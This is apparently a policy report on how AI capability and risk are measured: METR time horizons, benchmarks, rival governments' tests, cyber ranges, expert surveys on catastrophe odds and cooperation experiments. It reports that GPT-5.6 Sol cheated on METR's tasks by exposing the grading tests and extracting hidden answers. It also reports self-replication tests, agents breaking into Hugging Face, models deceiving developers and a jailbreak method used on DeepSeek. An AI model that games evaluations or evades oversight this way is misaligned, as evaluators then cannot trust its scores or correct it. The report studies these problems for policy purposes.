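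In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 and a half hours. In March it corrected a statistical error, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite had few tasks left that the model failed, and testers need plenty of those to find the point where a model fails half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes her colleague David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

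In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, code it hid in its intermediate submissions revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
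|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. There is no neutral way to choose among them. A model that breaks into the marking system has not shown that it can write the requested program, but it has shown some hacking skill, which is one of the things governments worry about.

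Statisticians outside METR have found problems that would remain even with honest models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. Counting the humans' failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the horizon's doubling time, which METR put at about seven months since 2019 and possibly less since 2024, changed by less than 10% in every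 version.

Two governments that used METR's method might agree on how fast AI is improving but disagree by a factor of five about how capable it is now. Agreeing on the rate would be enough for them to agree that the problem is urgent, but to limit capability they would also need to agree on its level.

METR has tried to repair the measure. On 20 November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving exponentially at some things but were weaker at work that called for judgment. METR asked the models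 to design new evaluations, and its staff did not find one of the designs useful.

METR has also tried measuring AI ability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. Below it, the AI is cheaper. METR applied this measure to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and six models had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. A government would find dollars easier to use than hours, but these results come from one contest, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

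### Test tasks and real work

The tasks in METR's suite have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of this and the small, biased sample of humans, we can learn almost nothing of substance from the graph. He is right that the hours on the graph don't carry over to ordinary work, but his conclusion goes too far, since the models that do well on METR's tasks have also become more useful to programmers.

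OpenAI's figures from its own research staff show that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures suggest that agents succeed half the time on OpenAI tasks of about two or three hours, months after METR's usual scoring had given GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of more than eleven hours. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark forecasts and such real-world data is widening. OpenAI's figures also have a weakness, because employees may have given the models different tasks as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких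 исследовательских задач* (2026).

### Scores that depend on the set-up

Testers usually run a model inside software called a harness, which gives it tools, keeps its notes and decides how many attempts it gets. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies, but the higher score is more useful for judging what the model can do in its makers' hands. If a treaty had set a limit at 80%, the model would have exceeded it with one harness but not the other.

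Some test problems also contain errors. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of repairing software, and found that at least 59% of those problems had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics questions. Even good tests become less informative as models solve more of them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well the model does without writing out its reasoning. The model solved so much of the test suite that the paper could place its time horizon only between 8 minutes and an hour.

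Epoch AI's answer to saturation is to combine many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a benchmark separates models only while they are in the middle of its range, since a bad model and a terrible one both score zero. Their Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model together, from a rule that in simplified form is

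score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 90%. By the formula, the newer model is about 2.2 points more capable. If the newer model then scores 50% on a hard benchmark and the latest model scores 90%, the latest model is another 2.2 points ahead. That puts it about 4.4 points above the old model, although the two never took the same test.

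The index has moved more steadily than METR's horizon. Epoch puts recent progress at 14 points a year, and OpenAI, using an internal version that starts later, puts it at 16.4. Scores on Anthropic's own version, however, have sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, in an 11-week investigation of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, found that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the faster growth shows up clearly only once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

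A foreign government could not check that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so even METR could not show its readers much of what it had seen.

The index also gives little information about any particular skill. Epoch AI finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

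Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since suggested that companies track the perplexity of their base models, which have been trained to predict text and have had no further training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The measure has no pass mark that every model eventually reaches, and it is hard to cheat if the test text is new to the model. But it doesn't measure the effects of later training, which includes most of the training in how to carry out long tasks.

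### Rivals testing each other's models

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It does not need permission, because the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Chinese researchers can test most American models only as customers, if the companies let them.

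In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American AI dominated.

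That month DeepSeek had published its own safety tests in *Nature*. It rated its R1 model as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when combined with DeepSeek's own filters. The two results can both be right, because DeepSeek compared its model with an American one from early 2024 and also tested it with the filters on, while CAISI tested the model without them, which is what a criminal would download. CAISI's report also measured how often models repeated what it called Chinese Communist Party narratives. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept that as a measure of danger, and including it makes the rest of the report easier to dismiss.

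CAISI's later evaluations were narrower. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025 but still trailed the leading American models. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek had estimated three to six months. Public benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of models whose makers have trained on similar questions, which may explain part of the difference. The American and Chinese governments also have a stake in the result. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has less at stake, cited outside estimates in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

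The difference in capability that a gap in months represents depends on the rate of progress. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a model eight months behind the leader has a horizon a little under half as long. If it doubles every four months, the horizon is a quarter as long.

Chinese institutes have tested AI models for danger as well as skill. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis of Chinese and American models in seven areas, with a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for automating AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports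 that several American companies released models with extra safeguards because they could neither prove nor rule out a similar risk.

Researchers have disagreed about whether AI models' ability to replicate themselves is already dangerous. In December 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, a computer with the necessary tools and asked them to make a working copy of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The group announced that AI had crossed a red line, although OpenAI and Google had rated their own, stronger models at the lowest level of risk. In April 2025 Britain's institute published a broader test with 65 tasks, including obtaining computing power and getting past identity checks. It concluded that current models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, though they could do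 many of the tasks involved.

The teams had observed much the same behaviour but defined replication differently. Copying files on a computer that already holds them is easier than renting servers under a false name. Like the negotiators in Vienna, who had a similar problem with the word "soldier", the scientists could reduce their disagreement a good deal by first writing down a definition.

### Joint testing by national institutes

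American and Soviet scientists settled much of their dispute over underground tests by measuring the same two explosions in 1988. Government institutes have begun making similar joint measurements of AI. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, but China has never joined.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, command of several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a given text. They found that small differences in method, and even in how each institute hosted the model, could change the results. In the second, Singapore and its partners tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages. The safeguards were generally a little weaker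 outside English, and the testers found that when another AI model marked the answers, people had to check its marking. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, models that act through software tools, and included cyber tasks.

These exercises tested methods of measurement, and none measured a danger that would justify a treaty. Friendly governments ran the same tests on the same model and still got different figures. They could work out why because they were willing to compare settings line by line. Washington and Beijing would have to be as willing to do this with more sensitive tests. The Group of Scientific Experts managed it during the Cold War, but with earthquake recordings, which neither side minded the other seeing.

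### From a score to a danger

Even if both governments agreed that a model had a time horizon of 12 hours, they would not know how dangerous it was, because nobody can calculate harm from a time horizon the way physicists calculate damage from a warhead's yield.

METR's reports show how evaluators get from test scores to judgments about danger. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, because the horizon was on trend and earlier analysis had found that models like GPT-5 were unlikely to automate AI research or escape and copy themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was no longer reliable, so METR used the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research. Both conclusions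 seem reasonable, but they are expert judgments, and an evaluator in Beijing could accept the measurements and still disagree with them.

The danger depends on factors that tests of a model leave out, such as who can use it, how well its safeguards work, and how well hospitals and power companies are defended. Terrorists with perfect instructions for growing a pathogen would still have to grow it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. These problems would be easier to handle if AI had one main use, as a strategic warhead does, but an increase in the length of tasks a model can complete mostly benefits the people who pay for it.

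### A simulated attack as a shared signal

Another approach is to agree on specific events to prevent rather than on a scale. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, among them Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines that included AI systems copying themselves without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out serious cyberattacks. Tests with a clear pass or fail could show when a model reaches such a line, and two governments could accept the result without agreeing on how capable the model was overall.

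The best developed of these tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Britain's institute built one called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. The institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, letting each use up to 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

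It is easier to agree on whether a model completed an attack than on its time horizon. The model either controls the network at the end or it doesn't, while a time horizon requires an estimate of how long a person would have taken. Both governments also already understand what it means to lose control of a network.

A failed test proves much less than a successful one. If a model has a 5% chance of completing the attack on each attempt, it has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% sure that its chance of success was below 5%. The British institute also found that models got further when it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. A state that wanted to keep its model below the line could choose a small budget and stop after a few attempts. The parties would have to agree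 on the budget and the number of attempts, as the SALT negotiators agreed to count every missile of a type as MIRVed once one had flown with MIRVs. The obvious equivalent for cyber ranges is to count a model as capable once any tester has recorded a success.

The range also has no defenders watching for an intruder and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the British institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Officials may give more weight to real incidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

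The governments would also have to share the test. Evaluators keep their best tests secret so that developers can't train on them, and a cyber range reveals which weaknesses its designers know about. Each government could build its own range and announce only that a model had passed, but neither could then check the other's claim. Scientists from the governments could instead work together to design a range from weaknesses that are already public, and replace it often.

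Even a signal that both sides trusted might not lead to restraint, because military cyber units would like to own a model that can take over a network by itself. If an American model passed the test, Chinese leaders might mainly conclude that they were behind. The signal would work better for dangers that neither government wants, such as a model that copies itself onto other people's computers against its makers' wishes. The Fudan and British teams have already built the first tests of self-copying, and they disagree mostly about a definition.

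## Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

Engineers can use the records of thousands of pumps to calculate the chance that one will fail. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so a government that wants a figure has to ask people for their judgment. Researchers have collected these judgments since 2016, and the answers range from 0% to 100%.

### What forecasters and researchers answered

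From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament on the risks to humanity up to 2100. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), it recruited about 170 people and gave them 59 questions. Half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or disease, and half were "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of an American government forecasting contest. Their record is on questions whose answers become known within a year or so.

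The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% among AI specialists and about 2% among superforecasters. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. The organisers could not score forecasts about 2100 in time to pay prizes, so they rewarded people partly for predicting what the other group would say.

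AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a much larger group, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 of them, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. Each respondent was randomly given one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the question about future AI advances in general, 10% for the one about human inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the one about the next 100 years.

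AI Impacts published its next survey round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a final sample of 1,580 researchers and a response rate of 10%. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

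The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about two possible futures, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. By 2030, AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

| Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
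|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Same | 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Same | No limit | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Same | 2100 | 10% |

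Even officials who accepted both of the panel's figures could disagree about the overall risk. If progress can only be slow or rapid, an official who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance gets an overall risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, while one who thinks it has a 60% chance gets 6.8%.

### Dates are a separate forecast

Newspapers often confuse when people expect very capable AI with how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe. Someone who expects such AI by 2035 may think it will be easy to control, and someone who expects it in 2070 may think it will probably kill everyone.

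Forecasts of dates are no firmer. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked when every occupation could be automated, which sounds like nearly the same question, they gave 2098. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median panel expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the expert's median date for that agreement is 2050.

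The panel also made a forecast that could be checked quickly. Its median expert expected the longest METR time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR recorded 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed. If these experts also underestimate progress over longer periods, their estimates for the rapid-progress scenario deserve more weight than those for the slow one.

### Why the answers spread

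Much of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and counted a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing one within five years if nothing changed. The institute's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people. When the institute asked its own panel about an event that killed 50 people or cost $100 billion, the median expert put the chance at 62% by 2050. AI Impacts' question includes permanent disempowerment, which might not involve any deaths.

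Estimates also differ in their time frames. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the odds that several researchers gave after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

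A 10% risk in one decade is far greater than a 10% risk by 2100. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the chance of disaster by 2100 would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. A 10% chance by 2100, spread evenly, is about 1.4% a decade. Neither conversion is right if the danger is concentrated around the arrival of the first superhuman systems, as Hubinger may well expect. But a reader who sees "10%" in both forecasts will think the two forecasters agree.

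Differences in wording alone can produce contradictory estimates. AI can't be more likely to destroy or disempower humanity through loss of control than through all causes combined. Yet in 2023 the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as those asked the general question, probably because mentioning a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records a different problem. The institute had asked its panellists what share of their colleagues would later say that the world matched a scenario of rapid progress, and had reported the average answer, 23%, as the scenario's probability. It corrected the report after a reader objected.

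Who replies to the survey matters less than one might think. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace points out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result does not come from worried people volunteering in large numbers. But half of those who had hardly considered the question gave 5% or more, which is a reason to have less confidence in the number. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names.

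Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but no technology has yet wiped out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

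### One sample, two headline figures

The 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. A few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. For example, if ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 50 and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean would be 15.8%. If the two highest answers were 20% instead, the mean would fall to 7.8% and the median would stay at 5%.

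Both the median of 5% and the mean of 16% are legitimate summaries of the survey. The median describes the researcher in the middle, while the mean suits an official who wants to give every researcher's view equal weight when estimating expected harm. A government that wanted to slow AI down could quote the mean, and one that didn't could quote the median from the same survey.

Close agreement would not prove the answer right either. Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys of experts.

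### What further evidence could settle

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to find out what would change forecasters' minds. The institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, discussed them for weeks and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. At the end, neither group had moved much towards the other, and the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

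"Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" looked for questions whose answers would narrow the gap between forecasters concerned about AI and those skeptical of the danger. One of the best was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the paper's calculation, the answer would close only about one of the twenty percentage points between the two groups' estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

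Part of the reason is that a person's present estimate is the average of what they would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If two people give the same odds to each result, the gap between them will on average be as wide after the result is known as before. So events before 2030 can bring them closer on average only if they disagree about what will happen by then.

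The same evidence can even widen the gap between two forecasters' estimates. Suppose evaluators found a system that could copy itself and resist shutdown, and a worried forecaster went from 20% to 30% while a sceptic went from 0.12% to 1%. The sceptic's estimate would have risen about eightfold, but the gap would have grown from about 20 points to 29. A joint test could have the same effect on two governments' estimates. Both governments might still become more willing to accept a limit, which matters more than whether their estimates converge.

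The deeper disagreement was about how the world works. The sceptics thought that people usually adapt to new technology and that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needs very strong evidence. The worried group thought that building something more capable than humans was so dangerous that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who called it safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites research which found that experts disagree partly because some know more than others about the main arguments on AI safety. Weeks of exposure to those arguments did little to change the sceptics' views, though, so ignorance is at most part of the explanation. The groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years.

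### Cold War leaders had no agreed odds either

Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, reported that Kennedy put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who sat in the same meetings, later thought the risk of nuclear war had been no more than about one in a hundred.

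American intelligence officers did no better on lesser questions. In 1951 they wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on that phrase. Their answers ranged from a 20% chance of an attack to an 80% chance.

Later experts have not converged:

- In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked 85 specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The median was 20% and the mean 29%.
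- In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, put the yearly chance of a crisis like Cuba's ending in a third world war at between 0.02% and 0.5%. Over 50 years that is anything from 1% to 22%.
- In 2024 experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 5% for a nuclear catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths by 2045. Superforecasters gave 1%.

The superpowers probably disagreed most about the likelihood of war in the early 1980s. The KGB ordered its officers abroad to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, including lights left on late in government offices, while most American officials thought it absurd that anyone could expect them to launch one. Both governments still more or less kept to the SALT II ceilings through those years, so their restraint did not depend on a shared estimate of how likely war was.

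### Whether agreement on the consequences is enough

Many writers argue that the superpowers needed to agree only on what a nuclear war would do. Reagan had said since 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and Gorbachev joined him in declaring this in Geneva in November 1985. A leader who believes that has reason to limit the weapons whether the yearly chance of war is 0.02% or 0.5%.

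Even this agreement was hard to reach. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. His rivals in the leadership made him take it back, because communist doctrine held that only capitalism would perish. In 1957 Mao Zedong said in Moscow that if half of mankind died, the other half would remain and the world would become socialist. Neither dispute was about the physics, and agreement about the bomb's effects had not been enough to get the Baruch Plan adopted. By the 1970s political leaders in Washington and Moscow had largely accepted mutual vulnerability, though some of their generals still planned to win a nuclear war.

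With AI, experts disagree about whether the catastrophe would happen at all. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the death of every human the most likely outcome and suggests that a self-improving AI might make new organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who also has a doctorate in biology, replies that growing a pathogen requires the right order, temperature and environment, and that the attempt would more likely fail. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody could prove such predictions wrong. Her objection is fair for the prediction as a whole but too strong for the individual steps, since biologists can test how much a model helps someone in a laboratory.

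Physicists could work out the effect of a thousand bombs fairly well from the effect of one, leaving aside the smoke. No AI incident so far can be scaled up in this way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed what a swarm of AI systems might do to a company, but this gives a sceptic little evidence about the risk of extinction.

Experts agree more about smaller harms. When the institute's panel considered events that would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, its members most often expected them to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Rivals who cannot agree whether AI could end humanity may find it easier to agree that neither wants its power grid to fail, though a grid failure gives them less reason for restraint.

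### What Chinese experts and officials think

No large survey gives a probability for Chinese experts alone. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey who had been undergraduates in Asia expected very capable AI earlier, and their median estimate of the risk was higher, but this group includes people from other Asian countries, and many of them now work in the West. In Kauk's study, language models from Chinese developers also gave slightly higher estimates than American ones, but this is evidence of little beyond what the models were trained on.

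Some of China's most senior computer scientists have publicly stated their concern. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University signed the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Zhang, Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning of an irreversible loss of human control. Others disagree, including Zhu Songchun, who heads an institute for general AI in Beijing and doubts that large language models will lead to general intelligence.

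Chinese officials have described the danger without estimating its probability. An official framework for AI safety, published in September 2024, lists the possibility that AI will one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that nobody could step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes were not under control. American officials could accept both statements, or read them as things governments say without committing themselves to anything.

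The Chinese and Western scientists who drew up red lines in Beijing in 2024 have continued to meet. In Venice that September they warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and called on states to prepare for emergencies together. In Shanghai in July 2025 they cited evidence that models had begun to deceive their developers. Their statements describe a shared view of the consequences but give no probabilities, so the signatories did not have to agree on whether the chance was 1% or 50%. The statements do not represent opinion in the signatories' countries, because the organisers invited people who were already worried. They do show that scientists from rival states can describe the danger in the same words.

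### Two attempts at a common assessment

After the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, governments asked Bengio to lead a review of the evidence. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) acknowledged that its experts still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) drew on more evidence but did not narrow the forecast. It says progress could plausibly level off by 2030, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, perhaps because AI speeds up its own development. It gives no probability of catastrophe. The institute's panel thought catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress, so a government can accept the whole review and still take almost any view of the danger.

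Governments have not bound themselves to it either. A disclaimer says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. According to Time magazine, China backed the 2026 edition and the United States declined to.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and report every year. Its obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses a fixed scale for probability words, with "likely" meaning at least 66%. Kent had wanted something similar for intelligence officers. Government delegates also approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line, which makes the summaries cautious and slow to produce but hard for governments to disown later.

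The UN panel on AI lacks that kind of approval. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Chinese and American scientists sit on the panel, but its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI.

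## Experiments and models on cooperation when the danger is uncertain

Experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and historical cases can't easily show whether that kind of uncertainty prevents cooperation. Economists test this in experiments by giving people money, threatening the whole group with a loss and varying what the players know about that loss. Game theorists use models to work out how rational rivals would race depending on how much they knew about each other.

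### A loss that a group can avoid together

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. The researchers had climate change in mind but did not mention it to the students, so the results may apply to any danger that people can avoid only by acting together. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, both nonbinding, and then contributed once.

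A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine students give 135 chips between them, a student who gives only the ten cheap chips saves €5, but the group falls short and the student loses €15. Even a selfish student will therefore pay the full share if the others do. Whether the loss is €10 or €20 hardly matters, since either is more than the €5 saved.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel picks it after everyone has contributed, each additional expensive chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each student. Every chip also pays each student 5 cents, so a student who contributes an expensive chip gets back 20 cents for €1, while the ten students together get back €2. The group would therefore do best to contribute all 200 chips, but each member would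 rather someone else paid.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) added 300 students and three narrower ranges for the threshold. If the range is 10 chips wide, each expensive chip removes a tenth of the risk and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.80. The break-even width is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. The table combines the two experiments.

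| Threshold in chips | Loss per student | Average group contribution | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
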